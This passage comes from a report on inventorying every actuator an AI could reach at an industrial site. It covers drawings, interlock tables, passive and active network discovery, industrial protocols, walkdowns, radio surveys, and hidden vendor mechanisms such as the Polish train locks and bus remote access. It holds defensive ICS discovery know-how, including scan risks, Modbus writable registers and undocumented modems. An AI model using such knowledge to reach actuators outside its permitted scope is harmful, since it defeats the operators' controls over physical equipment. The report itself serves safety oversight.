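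The copy that worked out the connections did not have the drawing. It inferred them from how a plant with those tags would normally fit together, so it is likely to miss an unusual connection even if the drawing shows it clearly. The transfer valve's pipe might be one. The copy that read the tags had instructions to ignore the symbols, so a valve without a tag would not be on its list. An operator could reasonably use this method to collect tags and compare them with the input/output list, but an engineer should check the connections.

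The Italian gas company Snam has about 11,000 regulating and metering stations, and its experts enter details of new and altered ones by hand. *Case Study* (Bailo, Buonora and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reads each station's design data, equipment list and P&ID, and uses the equipment list to correct its reading of the diagram. The software identified 95% of components according to the results table, or 93% according to the abstract, and read the equipment lists with 80% accuracy. Bailo and colleagues say it does very well on simple stations but less well on complex ones, which take up most of the staff's time. The software also adjusts its answer towards what the technical rules require and what Snam's other stations look like. That should help with a smudged symbol, but it could also introduce an error where a station really is unusual.

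A chatbot lists valves less reliably from an image of a drawing than from a structured version of the same drawing. Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026), in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, put 19 questions about one P&ID to GPT-5, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.76 from the image and 0.94 from a simplified graph of the equipment and its connections. On the two questions that asked for complete lists, such as every valve with its specifications, it scored 0.61 from the image and 1.00 from the graph. The grades include credit for relevance and coherence, so 0.61 doesn't mean it found 61% of the valves. The tests date from September 2025, and current models would probably do better from the image.

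All of these tests compare the software's answer with the documents, so software can get a perfect score by accurately copying an outdated drawing, such as one that shows a handwheel on a valve that now has a motor.

Matching supervisory tags to devices is a smaller job but still needs people. For a study on detecting attacks, Ike, Landen and colleagues (2023, *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time*) had to match the two sets of names for 11 industrial processes. A script helped where the names were similar, such as "VALVE.1" and "VAL-1". Otherwise they read the controllers' logic diagrams and matched the names by hand, which took under an hour per process. They still lost 8 of their 346 recordings of the supervisory software's actions to name-matching errors.

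The one-hour figure comes from small processes, with between 4 and 11 devices in each task. Ike, Phan and colleagues (2022) had released these processes in *SCAPHY*, as part of a collection of scenarios that can run in a factory simulator. Real plants have more devices and messier names. Even at ten devices an hour, a site with 2,000 would take one person five working weeks.

### Interlock tables, maintenance records and memory

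The operator also needs to know what the interlocks and the safety system can move, because an AI can trigger them without having permission to command them. The operator can look for this in cause-and-effect tables. Each row is a cause, such as water at 3.8 metres, each column is an effect, such as cutting power to the pump, and a mark where they cross means the cause should produce the effect. The columns therefore serve as a list of actuators. The marks show what the designers intended, but the program may do something else. At Taum Sauk, a table made from the original design would not have shown the later program change to the backup probes.

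A controller program can differ from its written rules from the start. Thirty of the programs that Chang and Khan used came with rules for their behaviour, 275 in all, and the original programs broke two of them. One program allowed the "high-high" limit, which should be the higher of the two, to be set below the ordinary high limit. Two in 275 is a low rate, but these were short benchmark programs that had not been through decades of modification.

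Maintenance records are useful because people repair and buy parts for the equipment they use, even if it isn't on a drawing. If the storeroom stocks motors for three sizes of valve and the P&IDs show only two, somebody should find out where the third size goes. Work orders can also date a change, which helps identify copies of the program and drawings that are too old to include it. But they often describe a device as "the valve by the north tank" instead of giving its tag. A storeroom may also hold parts for a machine that was removed years ago, and a valve that has never broken may have no work orders.

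Staff may know about changes that nobody wrote down. Specific questions work better, because asking whether the list is complete is unlikely to jog anyone's memory. Operators can be asked what they switch by hand during a power cut, and whether anything ever starts that they didn't start. Electricians and technicians can be asked what they changed the last time something failed at night, and which forced values they remember leaving in the controllers. Retired staff and outside contractors are worth calling too. People may be reluctant to admit to an unapproved change, so the questions should probably come from someone other than the manager who would have had to approve it.

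Staff memory is weak evidence by itself. At Taum Sauk, a company engineer could only guess why the backup probes were too high. The inventory should record who said what and when, as a lead to check. If an electrician remembers connecting the chlorine pump to the main pump's starter, that could save days of searching. Someone can then isolate the power, open the cabinet and see whether the wire is still there, which takes a few minutes.

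## Finding controllers and their functions over the network

An operator can count the output channels in a cabinet only if they know the cabinet exists. The waterworks' pump house might contain a second controller that a contractor installed to run a filter and never added to the drawings. If that controller is on the site's network, the operator can often find it without a physical search. They can read configurations stored on other equipment, record the network's traffic, or send queries and see which devices answer. Queries need the most care because they have accidentally set machinery moving.

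### Reading stored configurations

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies published *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, joint guidance on keeping a full record of a site's OT. It recommends using configurations the site already holds, including network equipment configurations and controller project files.

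A network switch, the box that joins the cables, keeps a table of the hardware addresses it has seen at each socket. If the table for the pump house contains four addresses and the inventory lists three devices, someone can trace the cable from the socket with the unmatched address. The first part of the address usually identifies the manufacturer. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommends checking these tables, reading the routers' configuration files, tracing wires by hand and listening to traffic.

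Firewall rules show which machines may contact which controllers. The supervisory system's communication settings list the controllers it polls and often the addresses it reads or writes in each one. An address it writes to is a good place to start looking for an actuator.

Switches typically delete an address after a few minutes without traffic, so a quiet controller may be missing from the table. The simplest switches have no readable table, and industrial networks often consist of many small groups of devices joined by simple switches (Niedermaier, Hanka and colleagues, 2019, *Efficient Passive ICS Device Discovery and Identification by MAC Address Correlation*). Stored files can also be out of date, but they are a sensible place to start on almost any site because an engineer can work from backup copies without touching the live equipment.

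### Listening to traffic

Passive monitoring tools read a copy of the network's traffic and send none of their own. The copy comes from a tap, a device fitted into a cable that copies everything passing through it, or from a mirror port, a switch setting that copies traffic to a spare socket. NIST warns that both can affect the OT system's performance, especially mirror ports. Installing a tap may also briefly disconnect equipment, so NIST suggests doing it during planned downtime.

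Many industrial protocols have no encryption, so a passive monitoring tool can read who sent a message, which controller received it, and whether the sender was reading a value or writing one. Listing the writes shows which commands are in use. If the AI runs on its own machine, its commands are easy to pick out. NCSC adds that passive monitoring can reveal undocumented changes, and that staff must then check whether anyone planned them.

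The traffic the tool can record depends on where its sensors are. According to NIST, installers typically put sensors between the control network and the office network. A sensor there could record an AI in the office sending a new target depth to the supervisory system. It would miss a command to open a valve sent from a touch panel in the pump house to the controller beside it. The operator needs a sensor inside the pump house to record that command.

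Niedermaier and colleagues tried a lighter form of listening that needs only an unused socket. Devices on an Ethernet network regularly broadcast short requests for one another's hardware addresses, and switches pass these to every socket. The researchers' software collected the senders' addresses and compared them with those of 8,499 known devices. Manufacturers often number their products in blocks, so a small distance

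$$d = |a_{\text{unknown}} - a_{\text{known}}|$$

suggests that two devices are the same product. Two identical Wago controllers bought together had addresses only 4 apart. But two Moxa units of the same model, made at different times, were almost 2.9 million apart.

The software found all 24 devices on a test network. It correctly named 16 products and identified the manufacturer of the other eight. No device was silent for more than about a minute during the 12-hour recording. The test was favourable, however, because a supervisory program polled every device for its status once a second. A controller that runs a filter by itself may send nothing for months. Niedermaier and colleagues note that a device with a fixed table of addresses may never broadcast the requests their method needs.

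This method shows that a controller exists but not what anyone commands it to do, since commands usually go directly to one device and never reach the unused socket. A tap or mirror port can record commands, but only those that someone sends while it is recording. If staff open the tank's drain valve twice a year at regular intervals, the chance that a two-week recording includes the command is

$$\frac{14\ \text{days}}{182\ \text{days}} \approx 8\%.$$

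A year-long recording would include it but might miss a command that staff use only in emergencies. No recording would include a command to open the transfer valve, because the controller opens the valve by its own rule. The supervisory system may still read the valve's position.

Passive monitoring suits a plant that has to keep running. The operator learns more from a recording that includes a start-up, a shutdown and a storm than from one of the same length that covers only ordinary days. Leaving the monitoring tool running also helps, because it can detect new controllers when they first communicate.

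### Sending queries, and what has gone wrong

Active scanning can find silent devices, so it can find the filter's controller even if nothing else ever contacts it. It also takes less time than waiting for every device to communicate. The simplest form is a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address in a range and records which ones reply. A fuller scan then checks which network services each device offers and may request its model and software version.

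The best-known accidents come from Duggan's report of March 2005. In the first, someone ran a ping sweep on a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm, whose controller was on standby, became active and swung 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of its reach. In the second, staff ran a ping sweep at a computer chip factory to make an inventory. A control system froze, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third, a gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network, and they strayed into a part connected to the supervisory system. That system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

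These accidents are more than twenty years old, and Duggan gives no dates, sites or product names. NIST's 2023 account of all three cites Duggan's report, so it is not independent evidence. But the explanation still applies to old equipment. Duggan writes that control devices have slow processors and are often on slow networks, and that faults in their network software can go unnoticed until a scanner sends something unusual. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) makes much the same argument about older devices on the power grid.

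Heavy network traffic can crash controllers even without a scan. In August 2006, two water pumps at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant failed after their controllers stopped responding, and staff had to shut down a reactor by hand. NIST reports that the controllers crashed in later tests when they received too much network traffic. The plant had installed duplicate controllers, but both were on the same network.

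There is also newer evidence from a laboratory. Samanis, Gardiner and Rashid (2022), in *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools*, compared 28 free tools and tried them on real Siemens, Schneider and Allen-Bradley equipment. They came across two failures:

- A widely used scanner, run with certain settings, put a PLC into a fault state. Its lights flashed until someone cut the power and restored it. The manufacturer couldn't reproduce the fault and replied that the product had reached the end of its life, although it was still in wide use.
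- A technique that several of the tools use left a device inoperable, again until someone cut and restored the power.

Samanis and colleagues left the effects on a physical process for later work, so their tests don't show what an attached pump would have done. None of the documentation they examined warned of problems using the tools on live devices.

NCSC allows scanning at a chosen time, as a way to find additional assets, but warns that it can slow, freeze or crash old devices. It tells operators to consider these effects and test for them first. Its other conditions are:

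- **Native protocols.** The scan should use industrial protocols and tools, not the ones designed for office computers.
- **Manufacturer validation.** The original manufacturer of each asset should have tested and validated the scanning method.
- **Maintenance windows.** Scanning during planned maintenance helps keep it from affecting operations.
- **Notice to the security team.** The people who monitor the network need to know the date, time and scope, so that they don't mistake a malicious scan for the planned one.

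Manufacturer validation may be the hardest to get. The maker of a twenty-year-old controller may have closed, or may give the same answer Samanis and colleagues received. The operator can then leave that controller out of the scan and send someone to look at it.

People are most likely to be working beside the machinery during maintenance windows, so an operator who scans then should keep them clear of anything that could move, or have electricians isolate its power. Duggan adds that control-room staff must know about the test and be ready to deal with problems at once. If the plant can be run by hand, people who can do so must be present.

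### Whether the extra information is worth the risk

Supporters of careful queries argue that an incomplete inventory is dangerous too. *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) points out that passive monitoring can't detect a service that never transmits, and recommends listening first, then sending each device queries it can handle. Samanis and colleagues also consider active scanning much more accurate.

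Niedermaier and colleagues write that operators of critical infrastructure should avoid active scanning because availability matters most there. *HAVE* (2026) calls scanning from outside incompatible with OT because unexpected traffic can trigger safety faults in a PLC. It proposes instead installing a program on the computer being examined and checking it from within. That could work for a supervisory computer, but an old PLC probably couldn't run one. NIST also warns that such programs can slow an OT device.

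Tests don't show that active tools always identify more. Niedermaier and colleagues ran six other tools on the same 24 devices:

| Tool | Method | Products correctly identified, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Niedermaier and colleagues' software | Passive | 16 |
| Nmap with industrial add-ons | Active | 10 |
| ZGrab | Active | 6 |
| PLCScan | Active | 6 |
| Netdiscover | Passive | 0 (manufacturers only) |
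| SinFP and p0f | Passive | 0 each |

The researchers were testing their own software on their own network, and the other tools were the versions available around 2018. The active tools' success depended mostly on whether they supported a device's protocol, so an operator would do better to check that a tool supports the site's equipment than to choose only by whether it is active or passive. The passive software works only from a device's hardware address, so it can't read the device's software version.

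Newer equipment isn't necessarily easier to identify. Samanis and colleagues found that several tools returned detailed information about an older Siemens device but much less about a newer one, and little about a Siemens touch panel. They ranked the tools by six levels of detail:

1. the device's network address
2. its open ports
3. its protocols and services
4. its manufacturer, model and software version
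5. settings specific to the site, such as a module's name
6. known vulnerabilities

A tool could reach the sixth level without identifying a single pump or valve. A scan helps an actuator inventory mainly by finding controllers that nobody knew about, and someone still has to read each one's program and count its outputs. At a small waterworks, checking the switch tables and spending a morning opening cabinets would probably find the same controllers with less risk. Scanning makes more sense for a company with hundreds of remote stations, provided it can first test the scan on a spare controller of each model.

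### How far protocols describe the equipment

After finding a controller, the operator needs to find out what its commands do. Some protocols let a device list named items and show which ones accept commands, while others provide only numbers. The table summarises what the public standards for four common protocols support. BACnet is mainly for building systems such as heating and ventilation, and IEC 61850 is for electrical substations.

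| Protocol | What a device can list | How to tell what is writable | What the site must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | No names, only numbered addresses in four groups | By group: two allow writing and two are read-only | The meaning of every address |
| BACnet | Objects, each with a name and a type | By object type, and from the manufacturer's conformance statement | The machine that each output drives |
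| OPC UA | Named variables, and methods that a client can call | From an access level on each variable | The machine behind each name |
| IEC 61850 | Standard functions, such as a circuit breaker | From a control setting on each controllable item | Proof that the wiring matches |

Modbus is the least helpful protocol for an inventory. Its writable groups are "coils", which each hold one on/off bit, and "holding registers", which each hold a 16-bit number. Each group can have up to 65,536 addresses, and under the specification, the manufacturer decides how they relate to the machine. A recorded command to set coil 7 to 1 could open the transfer valve, reset an alarm or do nothing. The operator needs the controller's project file or the manufacturer's address list to know which. An optional function can return the manufacturer's name and a product code, but not what coil 7 does. In tests by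 Samanis and colleagues, three tools that queried Modbus devices found only that the Modbus port was open.

Nobody should try to learn what a coil does by writing to it in a running plant. Reading it is safer but shows only its present value, and a 0 could mean a closed valve or an unused address.

A BACnet device keeps a list of its objects. A "binary output" object normally represents something the device switches on and off, such as a fan, and the standard requires its present value to be writable. For some other types, writing is optional, and the manufacturer's conformance statement should show whether the product allows it. BACnet also assigns each command to an output one of 16 priority levels. If an operator has set a fan to "off" by hand at level 8, a command from the AI at level 16 has no effect until the operator releases the override. As with a forced value in a PLC, a test could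 then wrongly suggest that the AI can't control the fan. Reading the output's list of active priorities before the test helps avoid this mistake.

OPC UA shows permissions most directly. Each variable has a general access level and another for the logged-in user. An engineer who connects with the AI's account can read the second to see which variables that account may write, without attempting a write. Methods, which are commands a client can call, have similar markings. An OPC UA server can also hide items from some users, so comparing the list with what an administrator sees can reveal missing items. Whoever set up the server chose the names, so they may not help much. "Xfer_Open" is a useful clue to the transfer valve, but "Output_07" is hardly more informative than a Modbus coil number.

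IEC 61850 comes closest to identifying the actuator itself. It has standard codes for equipment, such as XCBR for a circuit breaker, and a setting shows whether a client can control the breaker's position or only read it. The standard also defines configuration files that can link these codes to the equipment on the substation's diagram. An engineer can read the files without sending anything to a live device. Someone still has to confirm that the controller's output goes to the breaker shown in the file, since an electrician can move a wire without updating the file.

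Asking a live device for its list is an active query, so NCSC's conditions for scanning are sensible here too. These protocols also show only what the manufacturer or the site's engineers chose to make available, so a controller that drives 32 outputs could expose just three named variables.

### Serial lines and plain wires

NIST notes that automated mapping tools can only capture details from devices that use the internet protocol (IP), and that staff may have to document the rest by hand. Many older devices communicate over serial lines, which are simpler cables that carry data one bit at a time. A tap on the Ethernet network doesn't record serial traffic, so the operator needs a separate serial tap.

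A converter between the two kinds of network can hide the devices on its serial side. The 24 devices that Niedermaier and colleagues found included two Moxa converters, and their method would have counted each converter as one device however much equipment was behind it. Modbus gives each device behind a converter a unit number, but one of the tools that Samanis and colleagues tested returned only the first unit number it found. If the waterworks had three dosing controllers behind one converter, a tool like that could miss two of them. The converter's settings and the supervisory system's list of units should show how many to expect.

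The last controller may be connected to its equipment only by plain wires. Passive tools, scans and stored network configurations will not show a hard-wired device such as the transfer valve unless someone has named it in the controller or the supervisory system, and they will show no sign of the chlorine dosing pump. Unrecorded radios and modems can also connect equipment outside the network being examined. CISA acknowledges that owners may have to inspect assets and the surrounding process areas in person to understand a component's role.

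## Finding mechanisms that no record shows

The waterworks' pump house may contain things that appear on no drawing, in no controller program and at no known network address. To find them, someone has to examine the equipment itself or get its supplier to describe it fully. They fall into four kinds:

| Kind | On the tank | Closest public case |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment added or left in place without records | A time switch left behind after an upgrade still starts the main pump at 2 a.m. | Modems on port cranes |
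| Communication links that nobody listed | The filter's cabinet contains a mobile modem | Radios reported in solar inverters |
| Functions hidden in a vendor's software | The dosing pump's controller stops it after 10,000 hours, until the vendor visits | Locks in Polish trains |
| Remote access kept by suppliers | The pump's maker can log in and change its settings | Updates to electric buses |

One machine can have several of these at once, and the Polish trains had at least two.

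None of the public cases involves an AI, but an undocumented mechanism can extend or limit an AI's reach. Suppose the filter's supplier runs a web page that adjusts the filter through the filter's modem. An AI with internet access and the password could then move the filter's valves without passing through the site's firewall. Conversely, a pump that its maker has stopped remotely won't start when the AI commands it. That could be serious if the AI was relying on the pump to drain a flooded chamber.

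### Locks in Polish trains

The six longest trains of the Lower Silesian Railway were out of service, and SPS, the workshop responsible for them, couldn't work out why. The manufacturer, Newag, said a "safety system" had blocked them, but according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains*, the 20,000 pages of instructions never mentioned such a system. Each day a train stood in the workshop cost more than $1,000 in contractual penalties. SPS asked Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking competitions, for help.

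Dragon Sector read the trains' software and made its findings public in 2023. 404 Media reported that the control system had code that stopped a train from running if its GPS tracker showed it had spent a certain number of days at an independent repair company. The team also found code in another train that would make that train "break down" after a million kilometres.

The team also unexpectedly found a box labelled as a converter between UDP and CAN. UDP is a way of sending messages over computer networks, and CAN is a type of wiring that links controllers inside vehicles. Railway Supply reported that the box was attached to a mobile modem and that the train's computer sent it the status of the lock. The box presumably allowed remote communication with the train. But reporting a lock's status is different from operating the lock, so this isn't evidence that anyone stopped a train remotely.

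Newag denies disabling the trains. It says somebody hacked and modified the software, and that it had no physical access to the trains after delivering them. According to Newag's account in Rolling Stock World, the trains delivered in 2017 were out of warranty, other companies had maintained them for six years, and Newag told the authorities in 2022 that it had detected outside interference. Newag wanted the repaired trains withdrawn, saying they might be unsafe. Dragon Sector's members insist they did not alter the control code. Newag later sued them and SPS over alleged copyright infringement.

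The evidence that the locks existed is strong, because named specialists examined the code and published what they found. Who wrote them is more contested, though 404 Media states as fact that Newag did. A company competing with independent workshops would benefit most obviously from a lock that acts there, but a motive doesn't prove authorship. A government reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, describes an inquiry by Poland's competition authority into possible abuse of a dominant position. From December 2023 the authority sent more than 50 requests for information to Newag, other manufacturers, train operators, repair firms and Dragon Sector. No company was formally a party to the inquiry at that stage.

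The railway would have needed to know about the locks regardless of who wrote them. It could have traced every wire to the motors and recorded each one correctly without learning that a stay in the wrong workshop would stop the train.

### Remote access to electric buses

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. Fortune (2025) reported that the buses ran in underground mines to keep out external signals.

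The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air. The Yutong bus could, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, and the connection gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. So in theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The bus's cameras had no internet connection. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but its mistakes could also affect the bus.

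Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said its communication unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

Ruter's and Yutong's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ruter found a route to the battery and power supply, and a bus without power stops even if nobody can access its steering. But Yutong's statement that updates don't affect vehicle control is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding. Ruter's evidence of access is better than Yutong's assurance because Ruter is the customer, examined the bus and published the result under its own name. Ruter demonstrated a connection but did not report a shutdown.

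Other countries then checked their own buses, in different ways:

- **United Kingdom.** An inquiry that ended in January 2026 agreed that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible but found no evidence of sabotage, according to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. In May the transport secretary told Parliament that England had just over 600 Yutong buses. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), a summary of that letter, reports that the update rules require staff to install software in a workshop, not remotely.
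- **Singapore.** The Land Transport Authority stated in November 2025 that the country's 20 Yutong buses had no over-the-air capability. In January 2026 the government said that manufacturers had given assurances about remote commands and that independent technical assessments were under way.
- **Denmark.** The transport agency Movia released a review by the accounting firm EY in September 2026. It gave Movia no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. EY used questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reported.

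The Danish review and Ruter's test addressed different questions. EY asked whether the paperwork gave grounds for singling out Chinese buses, while Ruter tested what one bus could receive. Both could be right, because other makers' buses also take updates over the air. Sustainable Bus gives a new Mercedes model as an example.

The British rule on workshop updates controls what people do, but it doesn't remove any connection the buses have. An inspector would still need to find out whether the buses have a working modem and what it connects to.

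### Modems on port cranes

A 2024 US House committee report described cellular modems on cranes made by ZPMC, a Chinese company that made about 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes at US ports (The Watch, 2024). In a letter to the committee's staff that April, ZPMC denied responsibility for installing the modems. The committee thought ZPMC had probably installed them but wrote that the exact identity of those responsible "remains unclear". Chinese officials denied any involvement, and the American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach caused by the cranes.

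ZPMC's reported denial concerned who installed the modems, not whether the cranes had them, so their presence is fairly well established, but their purpose is unclear. A modem that sends vibration readings to a maintenance firm can look identical from the outside to one that accepts commands. A port that finds a modem can trace its wires to see whether they reach the crane's controller, then check whether the connection allows writing as well as reading. The SIM card is another lead, because somebody has an account for it and probably pays a bill.

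### Radios reported in solar inverters

Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses. Many can also change their output on command, which makes them actuators. They often have a documented remote connection for updates and maintenance, and utilities typically put a firewall in front of it.

In May 2025 Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported that US experts had taken apart Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices that the product documents didn't list. One source said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The sources would not name the makers or say how many devices they had found, and Reuters couldn't determine how many products the experts had opened. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the findings, according to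 the Reuters text carried by TechCentral. The trade publication pv magazine (2025) said it could not verify the report.

Because no makers were named, no manufacturer could answer a specific accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements". The US energy department replied in general terms that manufacturers often fail to disclose functions, that such functions may have no malicious purpose, and that buyers still need to know about them. The radios could be there simply because a factory builds one circuit board for several models and leaves the radio on all of them, even the ones it sells without a wireless feature.

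Experts also told Reuters that controlling 3 to 4 gigawatts could widely disrupt Europe's electricity supplies. An industry group linked more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity to Chinese-made inverters, so control of about 2% of that capacity could be enough. These figures show how much damage is possible, but they aren't evidence that any particular inverter has a hidden radio.

An operator therefore has reasonably firm evidence of hidden functions in trains, modems on cranes and supplier access to a bus. For inverters, the evidence is a reputable news agency's report, based on anonymous sources. That report justifies opening an inverter to look for a hidden radio, but it isn't enough to list one in the inventory.

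### Walking the site and tracing cables

A walkdown is a physical inspection that compares installed equipment and wiring with the records. NCSC tells operators to check whether the information they have gathered is complete, accurate, recent and consistent with other sources, and to investigate any conflicts. It considers this especially important on existing sites.

An inspector who only ticks off devices on a list will find what is missing from the site, but may walk past what is missing from the list. It is better to start from the equipment. In the pump house, an electrician and someone who knows the process could work like this:

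1. **Count the power supplies.** Each circuit breaker on the distribution board feeds something, and the inspectors find out what. They do the same for compressed air and hydraulic lines, which also drive valves.
2. **Examine each machine that can move.** At the main pump's starter, they list every wire that can start or stop the pump. They should find the controller's output, the float switch and a hand switch. If the old time switch is still there, this is where they would find it.
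3. **Look for outgoing connections.** A spare contact on the same starter leads to the chlorine dosing pump.
4. **Open every cabinet.** Each box inside needs a matching record. An aerial, a SIM card slot or an unlabelled box deserves a closer look.
5. **Follow each cable to its far end.** The inspectors photograph and label whatever doesn't match, and note the date.

Counting power supplies is useful because almost every actuator needs energy, even if it has no network address and no entry in the input/output list. However, some valves have a spring that closes them when the power fails, so cutting the supply makes them move. A device with its own battery may have no supply line, so the count can miss it.

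Cables often disappear into a pipe or a thick bundle, where nobody can follow them by eye. An electrician can disconnect both ends of a wire and test whether current passes between them. The electrician can also put a tone on one end and move a probe along the bundle until it picks up the tone. Either test could disturb a live control signal, so the electrician isolates the circuit first. At 15 minutes per wire, tracing the 32 outputs of one controller would take a full working day. On a large site, it makes sense to start with the controllers the AI can write to and the machines that could hurt someone.

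The AI should be unable to issue commands while people are working beside the machinery. The inspectors also need to know what else can start by itself, but they can't know all of this in advance because finding such things is part of their job. Locking off the power to each machine before touching it solves both problems, provided the machine has no second power supply.

A thorough walkdown has a good chance of finding a crane's modem or the Polish train's converter. It can't find the train's lock, because the lock is software and an inspector can't see it. It can also miss a radio soldered onto a circuit board inside an inverter, unless someone opens the inverter.

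### Listening for radios

A technician can use a radio survey to detect transmitters without opening anything. The technician first lists known transmitters to discount, such as phones, radios and licensed telemetry, then walks around with a receiver that shows signal strength at each frequency and moves towards any signal that nobody can explain.

A short radio survey works well for a device that transmits all the time, but like a short recording of network traffic, it can miss one that transmits rarely. If a mobile modem sends one brief burst a day, a two-hour survey has roughly a one in 12 chance of catching it. A receiver left in place for a week would be much more likely to catch it. Even then, a modem that transmits only when its maker calls it might stay silent all week, and a device that only receives gives off very little signal to find.

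Testing inside a mountain, as Ruter did, also makes a bus's signals easier to isolate. In a city, they are mixed with those of thousands of phones, while underground there are almost no other signals. But a mobile modem normally detects a mast before it transmits, so one that finds no mast may send nothing. Testers in a shielded place can get round this by setting up a small test network, with permission from the radio regulator where needed, and recording what the modem tries to contact.

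To trace an unexplained signal, a waterworks can switch off one cabinet at a time and see whether the signal disappears.

### Parts lists, acceptance tests and contracts

Some mechanisms are easier to identify by asking the manufacturer than by inspecting the product. NCSC suggests requesting a software bill of materials and a hardware bill of materials, ideally before buying. The hardware bill of materials lists the components inside the product. If it includes a cellular module but the manual describes no wireless feature, the buyer can ask the vendor what the module is for. If an engineer opens the product and finds a radio that isn't on the list, the discrepancy is more serious.

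But the supplier writes both lists, so an operator relying on them alone is trusting the party it wants to check. The lists also describe parts, not behaviour. A perfect software list for the Polish trains could have included every library in the control system without revealing the lock, because a lock can be a few lines in the maker's own program. The US energy department told Reuters that it was working on software bills of materials as one way to fill gaps in disclosure, but a software list can reveal a radio only if it includes the software that runs the radio.

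Acceptance tests, carried out at the factory, on site or both before the buyer accepts the equipment, usually confirm that it does what the contract requires. To look for extra behaviour, testers have to vary conditions that a normal test keeps fixed. They can set the clock forward several years, raise the running-hours counter, give the GPS receiver a false position, or cut the external connection. Cutting the connection is valuable for any vendor package because it shows whether the equipment needs its supplier's server to keep working.

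Contracts can make disclosure the supplier's duty and give the operator a remedy if the supplier conceals something. After the EY review, Movia said it would seek clearer terms on remote access, software updates and the reporting of security incidents, and Ruter is imposing stricter requirements in future purchases. The cases suggest some specific terms:

- a list of every radio, modem and SIM card, with the name of whoever controls each account;
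- every condition under which the software will stop or limit the machine, including dates, distances, places and running hours;
- no remote session or update without the operator's approval each time;
- permission for the operator to open the equipment, analyse its software and hire others to do so;
- the same duties for subcontractors, such as the provider of an update platform.

The fourth term would have been useful in Poland, where the people who analysed the trains faced a copyright claim. The operator has less bargaining power over equipment the site already owns, and the next chance to ask may be when a maintenance contract is renewed. NCSC advises prioritising third-party connections that can change a component's configuration or directly control the process, so those are the suppliers to call first.

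### Why a clean search cannot prove absence

Suppose a company owns 1,000 inverters of one model, opens 30 at random and finds no hidden radio. If a share $p$ of the inverters had one, the chance of missing them all would be about

$$(1-p)^{30}.$$

If 10% of the inverters had radios, the chance of the search finding none would be 4%, so the company can be fairly confident that the true share is lower. If only 1%, or ten inverters, had them, the chance would be 74%. The search is therefore good evidence that the practice is not widespread, but it could easily have missed a few altered units. Opening all 1,000 inverters would reveal only the radios that the engineers could recognise.

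Hidden software is harder to rule out, since it may do nothing until a particular condition holds. A controller with 32 on/off inputs has $2^{32}$ possible input combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Testing ten a second would take more than 13 years and still would not cover timers, counters or the order in which inputs change. A train running day and night at 100 kilometres an hour would need almost 14 months to trigger the Polish code that acted after a million kilometres. A tester could find such a limit in minutes by changing the distance counter, but only if they suspected it existed.

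Reading the program avoids the wait, and it is how Dragon Sector found the locks. It gives much better evidence than watching the machine, provided the reader has the exact version the machine is running and understands all of it. Vendor packages often contain several processors, each with its own software, and the buyer may have access to only one. A reader can also miss something the program's author disguised.

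A software update can make a correct result out of date. Railway Supply reported that, after the media covered the restarted trains, the trains received an update that removed the method for restarting them. Any machine that accepts updates can also gain a function after an inspection. Ruter addresses this by delaying the signals to the Yutong bus so that Ruter's staff can examine an update before it arrives. This is practical because the bus has only one outside connection to its critical functions and its systems are not closely integrated. Ruter expects later generations of buses to be harder to secure.

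The inventory should therefore record the search as well as its result. Nobody at the waterworks can support the entry "no radio", but the next engineer can see what to try from "no unexplained signal in a seven-day survey in March, filter running, cabinet not opened". If the AI's safety would depend on the filter having no modem, the operator needs a form of isolation that works even if the filter has one.

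## Checking the inventory for gaps and keeping it current

Drawings, controller programs, network records and a walkdown each give the operator a list of actuators, and the lists seldom match. Someone has to find out which entries are right and keep the inventory correct as the plant changes. The main official guidance on this covers how to create and maintain a "definitive record" of a site's OT, and was published by NCSC and its partners in September 2025.

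### What a definitive record contains

NCSC defines the record as a "continually updated, accurate and up-to-date view of the system". CISA (2025) announced the guidance as building on the previous month's asset inventory advice, which has 14 high-priority fields. The inventory becomes one source for a larger record that also covers connections, security controls and suppliers' access.

NCSC's definition of an asset includes "digital actuators", although it is unclear whether a valve controlled over plain wires counts as digital. NCSC also says that each asset's owner should record which other assets it depends on and which depend on it. Taken literally, that would link the chlorine dosing pump to the main pump that starts it.

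NCSC suggests seven sources: an existing asset inventory, design and safety documents, staff, passive monitoring, stored configurations, suppliers' parts lists and, with the precautions described earlier, a scan at a chosen time. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive and leaves out walkdowns, but CISA's August guidance includes physical inspection. An actuator inventory can hardly do without a walkdown, because a motor that somebody wired in without telling anyone may not appear in any of the seven sources.

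The guidance then gives four tests for whatever the operator has collected:

- completeness: whether a document has all the details or is a draft that needs more;
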